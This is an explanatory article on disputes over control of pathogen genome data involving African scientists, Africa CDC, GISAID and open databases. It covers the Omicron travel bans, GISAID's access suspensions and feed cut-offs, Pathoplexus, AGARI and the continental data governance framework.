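# African scientists and Africa CDC on control of pathogen genome data and unequal access in outbreaks

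## African sequencing, the Omicron report and the travel bans

A pathogen sequence is the genetic code of a virus or microbe. Laboratories read it from a sample and store it as text, often with the date and place of sampling. For SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, the text is about 30,000 letters long. Public health agencies use this data to follow outbreaks. Since 2020, African laboratories have produced far more of it than before.

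African scientists and the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, have been in dispute with governments, database operators and companies elsewhere over who should hold pathogen genome data, who should set the terms of use, and who should get the vaccines, tests and software developed from it. Much of the dispute goes back to the last week of November 2021, when scientists in South Africa and Botswana reported the Omicron variant and many governments responded by restricting travel from southern Africa.

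### What sequences are for

Viruses pick up copying errors, called mutations, as they spread. Researchers can compare the mutations in many samples to draw a family tree of the virus, which shows roughly which infections descend from which. A new branch that carries unusual mutations and grows quickly may be named a "variant of concern", the World Health Organization's (WHO) label for the most worrying variants.

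Test makers need sequences too, because a PCR test detects particular stretches of the genome and can fail when those stretches mutate. Moodley, Cengiz and colleagues (2022), in *Ethics and governance challenges related to genomic data sharing in southern Africa*, trace the first COVID-19 tests and the first steps towards a vaccine to a genome posted on the website Virological on 10 January 2020. Companies later used Omicron sequences to adapt their vaccines, and an adapted vaccine had reached parts of Europe and North America by September 2022.

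Anyone may download and reuse sequences from an open database, such as GenBank in the United States, without registering or agreeing to conditions. Registered-access databases admit only identified users who have accepted terms of use. GISAID, the registered-access database that holds most shared SARS-CoV-2 genomes, requires users to credit contributors and not pass the data on. Almost all African countries that shared coronavirus genomes did so through GISAID.

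### Who does the sequencing

Before the pandemic, many African countries sent samples to partner institutions on other continents for sequencing and analysis. *Africa in the era of pathogen genomics* (Mboowa, Tessema and colleagues, 2024), a commentary by Africa CDC staff, describes that arrangement as largely retrospective and academic. The resulting papers often came too late to help with the outbreak they studied. In 2020, Africa CDC and a group of public, philanthropic and private partners launched the Africa Pathogen Genomics Initiative (Africa PGI) to bring sequencing machines and skills to African public health laboratories.

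According to Africa CDC, the number of countries with sequencing capacity rose from 7 in 2019 to 40 in 2024. In that time, Africa PGI distributed 70 sequencing machines and gave short courses to more than 1,000 people.

According to the commentary, 53 of the African Union's 55 member states had shared SARS-CoV-2 sequences by 2022, up from 28 in 2020. This figure doesn't measure sequencing capacity, because a state can share sequences without owning a sequencer. Tegally, San and colleagues (2022), in *The evolving SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in Africa*, found genomes from 52 countries on GISAID at the end of March 2022, when 16 African countries still reported no sequencing capacity of their own. Angola, South Sudan and Namibia, for example, relied on laboratories elsewhere in Africa.

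Africa PGI certainly deserves some credit for the growth, but the baseline of seven probably understates what was already there. Tegally and colleagues counted 20 African countries able to sequence the coronavirus at home by April 2020, mostly because laboratories were already equipped for work on HIV, tuberculosis, Ebola and influenza. (The lower figure seems to cover public health laboratories, while the higher one includes universities and research institutes.) Supply shortages slowed or stopped much of this sequencing towards the end of 2020. Africa CDC and its partners revived it between April 2021 and March 2022 by providing 24 new machines, reagents for 100,000 samples and grants for ten regional hubs.

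The main argument for countries sequencing their own samples is speed. Tegally and colleagues found that the median time from taking a sample to uploading its sequence was 51 days when a country did its own sequencing, 93 days when another African country did it, and 113 days when the sample left the continent. Even 51 days is slow for an outbreak. Laboratories also need computing infrastructure, and Africa CDC found that only 13 of 39 public health laboratories had enough to analyse and store the data their sequencers were already producing.

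### The Omicron report, day by day

South Africa and Botswana were much faster than the continental average. *Rapid epidemic expansion of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variant in southern Africa* (Viana, Moyo and colleagues, 2022) dates the earliest known Omicron sample to 8 November 2021, in South Africa. *Genomic Perspectives on the Emerging SARS-CoV-2 Omicron Variant* lists one from 5 November. Nobody knew at the time that these samples contained a new variant.

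Routine testing gave the first sign of Omicron. A widely used PCR test checks several parts of the viral genome, and in mid-November South African laboratories began to see positive samples with no signal for one of them, the spike gene. Cases in the city of Tshwane were rising at the same time. Researchers sequenced eight of these samples and found on 19 November that all eight belonged to a previously undescribed lineage. They soon found it in 29 of 32 further samples from across Gauteng province.

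A laboratory in Gaborone, Botswana, had meanwhile sequenced four samples taken on 11 November as part of its weekly surveillance. The samples came from foreign visitors on a diplomatic mission and had mutations that looked strange. The laboratory told the health ministry on 22 November and uploaded the sequences to GISAID on 23 November. *Genomic Perspectives* reports that GISAID had released the first Omicron genome a day earlier, from a traveller who had flown from South Africa to Hong Kong.

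*Genetic diversity and spread dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 variants present in African populations* records that on 24 November the lineage was named B.1.1.529 and South Africa notified WHO. On 25 November the South African health minister and a team of scientists announced the discovery publicly. On 26 November WHO designated it a variant of concern and named it Omicron. Britain and Canada began restricting travel from southern Africa the same day, and other governments followed. By 16 December laboratories had found Omicron in 87 countries.

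The detection of Omicron was a surveillance success. Tegally and colleagues estimate that scientists detected the variant about five weeks after it arose. Alpha went undetected for about ten weeks in the United Kingdom, and Beta for about sixteen in South Africa.

### What the bans cost

Moodley and colleagues give a detailed account of the damage. One of them is Tulio de Oliveira, the bioinformatician at Stellenbosch University who led the team credited with identifying Omicron, so this is an account by an injured party. Many of its particulars are concrete all the same. Scientists at the University of Cape Town could not get Omicron reagents from their collaborators at the La Jolla Institute for Immunology in San Diego, because of the travel bans. That held up work on the very variant the bans were meant to stop. Medical supplies arrived late and academic exchanges fell through. Tourism,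 which by the authors' figure provides 18% of South African employment, lost heavily, though they put no price on the loss. Some scientists received death threats. "We had to put security in front of the lab," de Oliveira told a *Nature* reporter, whose article appears as Scientific American's *Are New Omicron Subvariants a Threat?*

Moodley and colleagues report that by October 2022, 75% of people in high-income countries were fully vaccinated against COVID-19, compared with 33% of South Africans and 23% of Africans. The travel bans did not cause that gap, and Moodley and colleagues do not claim that they did. Coverage depends on both how many doses arrive and how many people accept them. Their complaint is that companies had used the Omicron sequences to update their vaccines, yet the countries that supplied those sequences would probably be "at the back of the queue" for the result. This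 was a forecast, and they gave no delivery figures for the adapted vaccine. They did have a recent precedent in mpox, for which rich countries were giving stockpiled smallpox vaccine to their own vulnerable populations while African countries went without.

### De Oliveira's argument

De Oliveira argued chiefly that the bans punished transparency. *How should the world respond to the next pandemic?* (Spinney, 2022) quotes a tweet in which he asked "who will share early data again?" if the world kept punishing Africa for the discovery and outside scientists kept taking the data.

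The reasoning behind the question is roughly that governments can only ban travel from places where someone has found a variant, because they do not know everywhere it is. A country with good surveillance and honest officials therefore faces travel bans that a country with poor surveillance or secretive officials escapes. If governments do this often enough, some countries will report variants late or search for them less, and everyone will get less warning.

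In April 2022 de Oliveira threatened to limit data sharing if bans followed another discovery. "I would stop sharing data in real-time with the world," the virologist told *Nature*, adding that sharing with the South African government would continue. TimesLIVE's *Virologist issues warning to world over Covid-19 travel bans on SA* reported this in South Africa as a plan to stop sharing internationally, which is a little stronger than the original. De Oliveira had spoken of real-time sharing, so releasing data some weeks late would be consistent with the statement, though that delay would be enough to ruin an early warning.

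When Britain announced restrictions on 11 southern African countries, GISAID held Omicron sequences from only four countries, according to *Genomic assessment of invasion dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.1* (Tsui, McCrone and colleagues, 2023). At least seven of the 11 therefore faced restrictions without having uploaded any Omicron sequences. That makes the policy look even less discriminating than de Oliveira suggests. But it also complicates the argument, because withholding sequences would not have protected those seven countries from restrictions prompted by their neighbours' reports.

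### Did the bans buy time?

Governments had reasonable grounds for the travel bans. In late November 2021 nobody knew how severe Omicron was. Its spike protein carried more than 30 mutations, which suggested that vaccines might work less well, and in Gauteng the share of positive tests had risen from under 1% to 16% in three weeks. Tsui and colleagues describe the British aim as slowing the variant's growth at home while offering extra vaccination to people at risk. A delay of a few weeks could have allowed time for millions of booster doses.

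On 28 November, South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, called the restrictions scientifically unjustified and urged governments to reverse them. Moodley and colleagues also argue that the restrictions were disproportionate, because a government should restrict liberty only when no milder measure will do, and boosters and selective lockdown measures were available.

In *Phylogeographic evaluation of the effectiveness of Canadian travel restrictions in reducing SARS-CoV-2*, McLaughlin, Montoya and colleagues (2025) tried to determine whether Canada's bans worked. They started from about 9.5 million genomes on GISAID. For each variant, they drew ten samples of up to 50,000 genomes, half of them Canadian where the numbers allowed, and built family trees. They counted an introduction of the virus into Canada wherever a Canadian branch grew out of a foreign one.

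To estimate what would have happened without a ban, they related the number of introductions from the targeted region to the number of cases there in the days just before each restriction, then projected that relationship forward. They used the gap between projected and observed introductions to estimate how many the ban prevented. Finally, they simulated the outbreaks that the prevented introductions would have started.

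Canada's travel restrictions had almost no effect on the spread of Omicron there. From 26 November to 18 December 2021, Canada barred foreign nationals arriving from southern Africa and screened returning Canadians. McLaughlin and colleagues estimate that this prevented about ten introductions: six of the main lineage, BA.1 (with an interval from −4 to 16, so possibly none), and four of its offshoot BA.1.1. The averted cases were equivalent to 0.06% of Canada's BA.1 cases and 0.04% of its BA.1.1 cases. About 72% of the BA.1 lineages that took hold in Canada came from the United States, and southern Africa had accounted for only about 3% even before the ban.

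These shares are rough because the method tends to favour countries that sequence a lot, and the United States supplied 40% of the foreign BA.1 genomes in the samples. The paper does not convert its Omicron result into days of delay. But at the peak, about 74 BA.1 lineages a week were reaching Canada from the United States alone, so removing ten introductions over three weeks seems unlikely to have caused much delay.

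The same study also contains the best evidence in favour of travel bans. Canada's suspension of flights from India in April 2021, against the Delta variant, may have prevented around 900 introductions and 700,000 diagnosed cases, more than the number of Delta cases Canada recorded. A 17-day ban on flights from the United Kingdom may have prevented some 265,000 cases of Alpha and delayed its peak by about 34 days. McLaughlin and colleagues treat these figures as upper bounds, because they assume that each averted introduction would have spread as widely as the ones that got through. Even if the true effects were much smaller, travel bans seem to work when a variant is surging in one place and still rare everywhere else, but Omicron had already spread abroad when countries imposed bans against it.

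Evidence from Britain supports the same conclusion. Tsui and colleagues analysed 115,622 Omicron genomes, 48,748 of them from England, and identified at least 6,455 separate introductions into England. Eight of these gave rise to more than 60% of the English genomes in the dataset, and six of the eight probably arrived before the restrictions began on 26 November. Tsui and colleagues say they did not design the study to measure how many infections the restrictions prevented, so it cannot replace the Canadian estimate, but it does help to explain it. *Evaluation of risk-based travel policy for the COVID-19 epidemic in Scotland* reports that most of the first Omicron cases were in people who had not travelled, and infers that travel from the restricted countries mattered little by then.

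### Do bans deter sharing?

If travel bans only work early, they depend on early reports. McLaughlin and colleagues, who are broadly sympathetic to travel restrictions, suggest that fear of restrictions may lengthen the time between a variant's emergence and its detection. On this view, a government that closes its borders to the first country to report a variant makes its own next ban less likely to work. This is a serious argument, but it holds only if countries respond to bans by holding back data.

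Mboowa and colleagues write, on behalf of Africa CDC, that travel bans "created hesitancy about timely data sharing" among African public health institutions. Tegally and colleagues write that some countries are unwilling to share data openly and promptly for fear of bans. The two accounts are not independent, since Mboowa, Tessema and other Africa CDC staff co-wrote both papers. Their testimony is worth taking seriously because Africa CDC works with all 55 member states on how they manage and share such data, but neither group names a country or gives an example.

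What countries did gives less support to the argument that travel bans discourage reporting. South Africa reported the Beta variant in late 2020, and according to Moodley and colleagues, many of the resulting travel bans were still in force when its scientists found Omicron. They reported Omicron anyway, within a week of the first sequencing results.

On 1 April 2022 de Oliveira's colleague Eduan Wilkinson saw that South African researchers had flagged several abnormal genomes, which turned out to belong to two new Omicron lineages, BA.4 and BA.5. The team again shared what it had found, sending samples to researchers in South Africa and the United Kingdom and to government health institutes in the United States and China. *Prior COVID infections and today's vaccines likely won't help* (Sguazzin, 2022) reported that by 29 April de Oliveira was publicly describing findings that the new lineages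 could probably evade existing immunity. The threat to stop sharing if there was another ban dates from the same month, but no such ban followed. *Mapping the Early Dispersal Patterns of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.4 and BA.5 Subvariants* describes a Europe that had by then dropped most of its travel rules. The team therefore kept sharing after the Omicron bans, but this episode cannot show how it would have responded to a third round of bans.

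Tegally and colleagues report that the average time from sampling to upload across Africa fell from 182 days in the last quarter of 2020 to 50 days in the last quarter of 2021. This doesn't show whether the travel bans deterred other countries from sharing, because more than half of that final quarter came before the bans. The data also stop at the end of March 2022, so if a ministry worried about bans held back a December sample until May, the sample would be missing from the dataset and the average would look better. Tegally and colleagues warn that sequencing of recent samples may have been unfinished. The rise to 53 sharing states doesn't rule out deterrence either, because a state that shares late still counts as having shared. A fair test would compare each country's upload times before and after November 2021, and would wait long enough to include late uploads.

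South Africa and Botswana have some of the strongest surveillance programmes on the continent, and scientists with international reputations to keep. If travel bans deter anyone from reporting a variant, they will more likely deter a health ministry with less to gain from publicity, and no dataset would fully reveal what it withheld. The evidence fits a modest deterrent effect about as well as it fits none, so any guess would be worth little.

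Africa CDC has since made the same argument about Ebola. In July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Africa CDC urges U.S. to remove Ebola-related entry restriction on Uganda* (2026), its director-general, Jean Kaseya, asked the United States to lift an entry suspension on Uganda, which had recorded no new confirmed Ebola case for a month and had followed up all 836 known contacts. The agency argued that countries that detect early and report openly deserve recognition and support, and it proposed replacing the suspension with screening at departure and arrival. In November, it backed Kenya against Saudi restrictions that followed an imported case, in a statement published by allAfrica as *Africa CDC Stands With Kenya, Calls for Lifting of Unjustified Ebola Travel Restrictions* (2026). Both countries had confirmed their cases despite the travel bans South Africa faced after reporting Omicron in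 2021, but Ebola patients are harder to conceal than sequences, which a laboratory can withhold for months without outsiders noticing.

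## GISAID and the dispute over who sets the rules of access

Laboratories can withhold sequences without anyone noticing, so a database has to give them a reason to upload. GISAID grew partly out of Indonesia's refusal in 2007 to send samples of H5N1 bird flu to WHO. Moodley and colleagues recount that a journalist had told Indonesian officials that an Australian company planned to make a vaccine from the samples, with no arrangement for poorer countries to get doses. Many scientists also feared that rivals would download their unpublished sequences from open databases such as GenBank and publish first. GISAID opened its influenza database in 2008 as an alternative to these open databases, and began hosting SARS-CoV-2 genomes in January 2020.

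### What users and contributors agree to

New users give GISAID their name and employer and accept an access agreement. GISAID (2011) wrote the agreement for its influenza database and invoked the same wording in a coronavirus dispute in 2023. Anyone who publishes results must credit the laboratories that obtained and sequenced the sample. Users must also make "best efforts to collaborate" with the laboratory that obtained it. They may not share data with unregistered people, and GISAID tells them not to restrict other people's use of it, for example by including part of a sequence in a patent application.

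Contributors also give up the option of delaying a sequence's release until their own paper appears, which, as GISAID points out, conventional open archives allow. They grant every registered user an irrevocable, royalty-free licence, on the understanding that some users will develop vaccines and tests. The agreement gives contributors a good deal of protection against scooping, but it does very little about Indonesia's complaint, because it does not oblige a company that designs a vaccine from a South African sequence to pay South Africa or supply it with doses.

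GISAID enforces these rules itself. It can suspend access without notice. A breach ends a user's rights automatically, and GISAID may also end them "for any or no reason" with 30 days' notice. A user who contests a decision must go to arbitration in Germany. In its guidance to users, GISAID describes suspensions as rare and gives narrower grounds for them: scraping the site with automated programs, making data available elsewhere, or failing to answer its compliance team.

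### Why African scientists wanted conditions

Moodley and colleagues describe a split in which prominent scientists in North America and Europe called for unrestricted access, while scientists from Africa wanted protections like GISAID's. The African argument starts from unequal capacity. If a laboratory with one sequencer and little computing power uploaded fifty genomes to GenBank, a well-equipped group abroad could download them the same afternoon and draft a paper before the first laboratory had finished its analysis. Most African public health laboratories were in roughly that position because they were short of computing infrastructure.

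The suspicion also has a history. In 1976 the Congolese microbiologist Jean-Jacques Muyembe-Tamfum sent blood samples to Belgium, where researchers isolated the Ebola virus, and the Belgian microbiologist Peter Piot received sole credit for the discovery. (Piot later said that more should have been done to correct this.) During the west African Ebola outbreak of 2013–14, about 50,000 samples left the continent without consent or export permits. Both episodes concerned physical samples, so a database agreement would not have prevented them, but they help to explain why a promise of credit matters to laboratories that have seen others take it. The practice is usually called *helicopter science*. In a profile carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the epidemiologist Emma Hodcroft calls de Oliveira an important voice against it.

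Contributors elsewhere made the same case. *Scientists call for fully open sharing of coronavirus genome data* (Van Noorden, 2021) quotes Senjuti Saha, a microbiologist in Dhaka, who had seen academics in wealthier countries use data from poorer ones out of context, without consulting or crediting the people who produced it. Saha worried that a push for more openness would lead laboratories to hold sequences back until they had analysed them. If that is right, a database with conditions will receive more data, sooner, than one without.

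GISAID's preferred evidence for this is that laboratories choose it. *The average Nation shares 90% of its SARS-CoV-2 genetic sequence data exclusively* (GISAID, 2026) reports that average for 222 countries and territories at the end of January 2026. Each country or territory counts equally, so Jersey, with one sequence, has as much weight as the United States, with 5.4 million. The United States and the United Kingdom together supplied about half of the 17.6 million sequences but have almost no effect on the average.

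Exclusive use of GISAID also does not show that contributors prefer its terms. GISAID has no mechanism for forwarding sequences to other databases, so a laboratory that wants its data in another database as well has to submit them twice. Rolf Apweiler, co-director of the European Bioinformatics Institute, told Van Noorden that some scientists may wrongly believe GISAID passes their data on. The figure is better evidence that countries depend on GISAID, because for most of them, whoever runs it controls the only shared copy of most of their coronavirus data.

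### The open-data reply

Apweiler and others released an open letter on 29 January 2021, and more than 500 scientists signed it. They asked laboratories to post genomes in GenBank or its European and Japanese partners, arguing that GISAID's rules slow research. Researchers who build a family tree from GISAID genomes cannot publish the genomes alongside it, so anyone who wants to check or extend the tree must register and put the dataset together again. These delays accumulate in an emergency, when dozens of groups want to build on each other's work within days. Guy Cochrane, who ran the European archive, added that GISAID holds assembled genomes without the raw readings from the sequencing machine, which researchers need to tell a real mutation from a machine error.

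Neither side disputes that open data are easier to use. The 2023 review *Towards a post-pandemic future for global pathogen genome sequencing* calls unrestricted sharing in many respects ideal for outbreaks, but says its success depends on whether data producers are comfortable uploading. When the letter appeared, GISAID had more than 450,000 SARS-CoV-2 genomes, while the European open-data portal had 55,000 assembled genomes and 270,000 sets of raw data. That gap fits the view that GISAID's conditions attract contributors, though its early lead could explain much of the difference. A proper test would compare how fast similar laboratories upload under each set of terms, but that comparison is missing.

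*Critics decry access, transparency issues with key trove of coronavirus sequences* (Wadman, 2021) describes a much-cited complaint that had little to do with the conditions. Angie Hinrichs, a software developer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, applied to GISAID for a data feed in December 2020. Hinrichs did not get one, and also lost access to two convenient bulk files. Repeated emails did not restore it, and Hinrichs had to download sequences 10,000 at a time while other users could download the whole dataset at once. GISAID explained such differences by saying it needed to know who was using the data and why.

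People who think access should carry conditions can still object to how GISAID enforces them. A contributor who wants users to register and give credit also has good reason to care whether users who are refused access can find out why and appeal to someone independent. Most of the argument in 2021 was about the conditions, whereas the disputes of 2023 were mostly about how GISAID enforced them.

### The suspensions of March 2023

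In January 2020, researchers from the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC) took samples at the Huanan seafood market in Wuhan. About three years later, they uploaded sequences from those samples to GISAID. An international group of scientists downloaded the data before China CDC had it hidden again. In material from one part of the market, the group found genetic traces of raccoon dogs and the coronavirus but none of humans, which appeared to favour an animal origin for the pandemic. China CDC had its own paper on the samples under review.

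The emails show that on 13 March GISAID (2023) warned Florence Débarre, a member of the group, that publishing before China CDC would be scooping. It added that the group had not made best efforts to collaborate, because China CDC reported that the scientists had only announced their intention to publish. The group released its report anyway. On 21 March GISAID told 11 scientists, including Débarre, Edward Holmes, Kristian Andersen and Michael Worobey, that it had suspended their access because none of them had answered the warning. It had sent that warning only to users it then knew had the data, so some of the 11 may never have received it.

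Other accounts give slightly different dates. In a public statement, GISAID (2023) dated its warning to 14 March, while The Hindu (2023) reported that the suspension began on 20 March and ended on 21 March. The notice is dated 21 March, though GISAID may have cut access before sending it. In a separate article, The Hindu cited a 22 March tweet by one of the scientists, who said the group had sent proof of its attempts to collaborate and had regained access. The suspension therefore lasted a day or two at most.

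GISAID had a real promise to keep to its contributors, and one of them had complained. Telling a contributor that you are about to publish their data is barely collaboration. But the 2011 agreement has no rule about who publishes first. GISAID read one into the words "best efforts" and relied on the complainant to establish that the 11 had not made such efforts. Angela Rasmussen, one of the 11, argued that the group had an ethical duty to share findings about the pandemic's origin that others had kept from the public for at least a year. An independent panel could have weighed that argument against China CDC's interest in its paper. Instead, GISAID decided alone and reversed its decision almost at once.

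No African laboratory was involved in this dispute. African contributors could take some comfort from it, because GISAID had acted against well-known scientists on a contributor's behalf. However, that contributor, China CDC, was a large state agency whose cooperation GISAID badly needed. François Balloux, a geneticist at University College London, suggested at the time that keeping the agency's cooperation might matter more than getting an analysis sooner. It is unclear whether GISAID would do the same for a small laboratory in Lusaka or Bangui.

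In April 2023, *Control Issues*, an investigation in the magazine *Science*, reported opaque governance at GISAID and arbitrary decisions about access. Lawrence Gostin, a professor of global health law, told the South China Morning Post (2023) that the revelations would erode trust in an organisation that behaved in "secretive and punitive" ways. Two years earlier, a dozen scientists had already complained to Wadman of unexplained interruptions and threatening legal letters. Many spoke anonymously because they feared losing access to the data.

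In its own statement on 13 April, GISAID said that the agreement applies equally to all users and that it halts access only in rare cases, when it cannot reach the people involved. It also acknowledged that its governance had not kept pace with its growth to more than 50 staff in 18 countries. This was a fairly large concession, because GISAID was already judging disputes between its users.

### African seats at GISAID

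In October 2022, Moodley and colleagues supported GISAID's protections but found it concerning that its governing bodies had no African members, and recommended that it appoint some. African comment on the 2023 suspensions is hard to find. *A pan-African pathogen genomics data sharing platform to support disease outbreaks*, published in May 2023, attributes the success of pandemic data sharing partly to "perceived trust in international data repositories". It also notes researchers' concerns about inequitable sharing arrangements and the lack of a central African archive alongside the global ones. Africa CDC later set out to fill that gap with AGARI.

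GISAID has since made some of the appointments. By June 2026, GISAID's *Governance & Expertise* listed Amadou Alpha Sall, of the Institut Pasteur in Dakar, and de Oliveira among the 12 full members of its Scientific Advisory Council. Francine Ntoumi, of the Republic of the Congo, sits on the three-person committee that picks the council's members.

These are senior people, but the council has little power. Under GISAID's terms of reference, the council gives scientific advice, its deliberations are confidential, and the secretariat confirms the members of the committee that appoints it. African scientists can now advise GISAID, but none sits on the Compliance Board, which reviews possible misuse of data and GISAID's enforcement. GISAID formed the board in 2022, and its three members come from Switzerland, Germany and Indonesia.

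### The lost data feeds

Ordinary users download sequences through GISAID's website. During the pandemic, GISAID also gave a few people a feed, a large file of sequences and sampling details that it kept up to date, so that they could run public dashboards. One recipient was Trevor Bedford of Nextstrain, a website that draws family trees of viruses as new sequences come in.

GISAID ended that feed on 1 October 2025. Bedford and Neher (2025), in *Interruption to GISAID-based SARS-CoV-2 sequence analyses*, describe the exchange that followed. GISAID cited low use, saying that only 79 users had downloaded Nextstrain's regional data packages between March and September, 88 times in all. Bedford and Neher answered that the packages were a by-product, made because GISAID's terms stopped them from sharing the data directly. The feed existed for the public dashboard, which had more than 36,000 visitors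 in the same seven months. Their argument is stronger on this point, since the emails they published show that the feed began in January 2020 and the packages only in May.

GISAID has a stronger argument that a custom data feed is different from access to the database. Bedford could still use the database like anyone else, and nobody is entitled to a custom file. GISAID also offered to run Nextstrain's software itself and return the finished trees. Bedford and Neher did not think this workable, because they continuously revise their methods and want to keep their analyses separate from other people's. They were open, however, to GISAID publishing its own page of trees.

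In January 2026, GISAID (2026) defended its decisions on four feeds. It wrote that it had agreed to support all 56 of Nextstrain's trees, and that the developer had accepted the offer but never followed up. It alleged breaches in the other three cases. It said that an evolutionary biologist had shared login details and data had reached people who had not registered. It also said that the developers of a second dashboard had left it out of date for long periods while still using the feed.

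The third dashboard had let anonymous visitors retrieve the details of over 17 million genomes. Its developer denied that anyone could ever download sequences in bulk. GISAID replied in *Individual Three redacted correspondence 20 Jan 2026* (2026) that the dashboard exposed every difference between each genome and a standard reference genome, so anyone with the reference could use them to reconstruct the full sequence. If that is accurate, the developer broke the promise that contributors cared about most, and GISAID was right to act.

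In February 2026, Bedford and Neher replied in *Joint response to GISAID regarding termination of SARS-CoV-2 data feeds* that they had heard nothing from GISAID since November and assumed the feed had ended permanently. They repeated that GISAID had misdescribed its purpose, and announced a joint response with members of COG-UK, outbreak.info and CoV-Spectrum, the other affected projects. Nextstrain still updates trees every week with data from GenBank and its partners, but these trees have geographical gaps because many countries submit mainly to GISAID. Bedford and Neher invite laboratories that want their sequences on the trees to submit to the open databases. An African laboratory that chose GISAID for its protections must now give them up if it wants its new sequences on the most widely used trees.

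Three of the four cases concern whether users kept to what they had agreed, and in one of those the Compliance Board upheld GISAID's decision on appeal. In the fourth, Nextstrain lost its feed without being found to have misused it. When Bedford asked whether a standard feed was available to outside websites and how to request one, GISAID did not reply. The lack of a published rule seems harder to defend than any of the conditions, because public health agencies had come to rely on the service.

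### Pathoplexus

An article in Think Global Health argues that governments cannot build a multilateral system around a private body that can cut off data on its own authority. It also criticises the open databases, which allow anonymous downloads and have almost no governance. A government that runs one could cut its funding or block access in a political dispute. The article calls for access that is open but traceable, since dropping the conditions on access would not make anyone accountable.

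Pathoplexus, a database for human viruses that scientists launched in August 2024, is one attempt to keep conditions on data use while making the rules public. PHA4GE, an alliance of public health genomics specialists, introduced it as combining open-source software with transparent governance. Contributors can release sequences openly at once or restrict their use for a limited period, during which others can see and analyse them but face limits on publishing from them. *The 35th Annual Meeting of the Society of Virology (GfV) in Heidelberg* reports that Hodcroft, a co-founder of Pathoplexus, told a 2026 virology meeting that its philosophy is that openness and fair attribution should coexist.

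The time limit is a sensible compromise because a laboratory gets a head start on its own data and everyone else knows when the restriction will end. However, Pathoplexus is still small, with hundreds of thousands of sequences compared with GISAID's 17.6 million for SARS-CoV-2 alone. Pathoplexus needs more funding to become a dependable alternative, and it has put off deciding whether to adapt its software to the PABS system being negotiated. It has not yet had to apply its published rules to a complaint like the one China CDC brought to GISAID in 2023.

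## African control of sequence data and a share in the benefits

GISAID and GenBank hold African sequences under rules that African governments did not write. Africa CDC wants Africans to store, govern and use the genome data that Africa produces, and wants countries that share data to receive benefits in return.

### Africa CDC's case

In *Building the future of pandemic preparedness*, Kwenda and Tanui make a practical argument for a shared archive on behalf of Africa CDC and its partner, the African Society for Laboratory Medicine. They note that valuable sequences have often stayed inside national laboratories, so a health ministry may not know that a neighbouring country has found a new mpox variant. A shared archive would let the ministry prepare before the first case crosses the border.

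In Gavi's *African scientists are working to pool data that decodes diseases*, Alan Christoffels and Sofonias Tessema, who helped plan the archive, ask whether African data will continue to be "exported" while the intellectual property moves offshore. Mboowa and colleagues want any sharing arrangement to guarantee countries a fair share of the benefits and protect them from penalties for what they report, such as the travel bans that followed Omicron.

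An African archive can record which laboratory produced a sequence and let governments decide who sees it. But it can't stop another government from closing its borders, and storing a sequence on an African server doesn't by itself oblige a vaccine maker that uses it to give anything in return. African states need commitments on both from governments and companies elsewhere, which they are seeking in the talks on the WHO Pandemic Agreement.

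### AGARI

Africa CDC launched the Africa Genome Archive for Response and Insight (AGARI) in Addis Ababa on 21 November 2025. Christoffels, who directs the South African National Bioinformatics Institute, led the project. The University of the Western Cape, which houses the institute, credits Hominum Global and OpenUpSA with much of the current technical work. AGARI is African-led, but it has relied on some outside money and expertise. The Mastercard Foundation supported it, and Christoffels and Tessema had earlier listed a software team at the Ontario Institute for Cancer Research among the partners.

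The platform stores sequences and related information, which health officials can combine with case data to map how an outbreak is spreading. According to Africa CDC (2025), member states keep control over their data. The launch announcement does not explain who approves requests for access, whether researchers outside Africa can make them, or whether AGARI passes sequences on to global databases. If AGARI, like GISAID, does not forward sequences, a laboratory that wants its data in AGARI, GISAID and GenBank will have to upload them three times.

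Africa CDC calls AGARI a "centralised hub", and Kwenda and Tanui call it both centralised and sovereign. AGARI's backers thus describe a central archive, whereas in 2024 Mboowa and colleagues had planned a federated system, in which data stay with the institutions that hold them and users query them there. "Sovereign" refers to who decides about access, and a country can keep that decision without keeping the files. Its control still depends on the operator's rules, however, and contributors to GISAID are in a similar position. The main difference is that Africa CDC belongs to the African Union and so answers to its member states.

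Kwenda and Tanui write that the true measure of AGARI's success will be how widely countries adopt it. The 2026 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo was an obvious early test. In *Pandemic Talks*, Cullinan (2026) quotes Alexandra Finch, of the Panel for a Global Public Health Convention, on how scientists shared sequences in recent Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks. Finch named GenBank, GISAID and Pathoplexus, but not AGARI. This is weak evidence that nobody used AGARI, because Finch was giving examples of different kinds of database, and governments could share sequences through AGARI without outsiders noticing. It would be much more informative to know how many Ebola genomes Congolese laboratories uploaded to AGARI and how soon ministries in neighbouring countries saw them.

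### The continental framework

AU member states are also working on common rules. In October 2026 they validated the African Continental Health Data Governance Framework, according to an Africa CDC announcement on allAfrica, *AU Member States Validate African Continental Health Data Governance Framework* (2026). The framework covers health data generally, from electronic patient records to disease surveillance, and the announcement does not mention pathogen genomes.

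The framework has been validated but not yet adopted. Africa CDC still has to add the agreed amendments and take the text through the African Union's policy process, and expects the Union to consider it in 2027. Each government would then have to put the framework into practice through its own laws and institutions.

The framework proposes a federated approach, in which countries exchange information while keeping oversight of their national systems. AGARI does not obviously fit this approach. Africa CDC could leave the original files in national databases and use AGARI as an index to them, or it could accept a central archive as long as each country controls its own files. The second option would require much less work from national laboratories.

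### What the laboratories can support

Only a third of the public health laboratories in Africa CDC's survey could handle the data they already had. Mboowa and colleagues expected African public health laboratories to be able to generate at least 3.6 petabytes within three to five years. Finished virus genomes take up little space by comparison. At one byte per letter, all 17.6 million coronavirus genomes on GISAID would take up about half a terabyte, which fits on a laptop. Most of the burden must come from raw machine readings, larger genomes, and the computing needed to analyze them.

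Fast internet connections and trained staff are also scarce. Broadband speed in Africa averaged 21 megabits per second in 2023, against 73 globally. Mboowa and colleagues estimate that public health laboratories need at least 939 specialists, including 224 bioinformaticians, and say that one- or two-week courses are not enough to train them.

AFROSCREEN, a programme coordinated by three French research institutions, set up or strengthened sequencing in 13 African countries. The AFROSCREEN consortium (2026) reports in *Strengthening microbial genomics capacity in Africa for epidemic preparedness* that negotiations with a major sequencing supplier stalled for several months and that customs held reagents at an airport for several more. Some of these delays occurred during the Omicron wave. A country that can't get reagents can't produce new sequence data, even if it owns the data it already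 has. The programme also depended on a single donor, and its partners warned that sequencing might decline when the money ran out.

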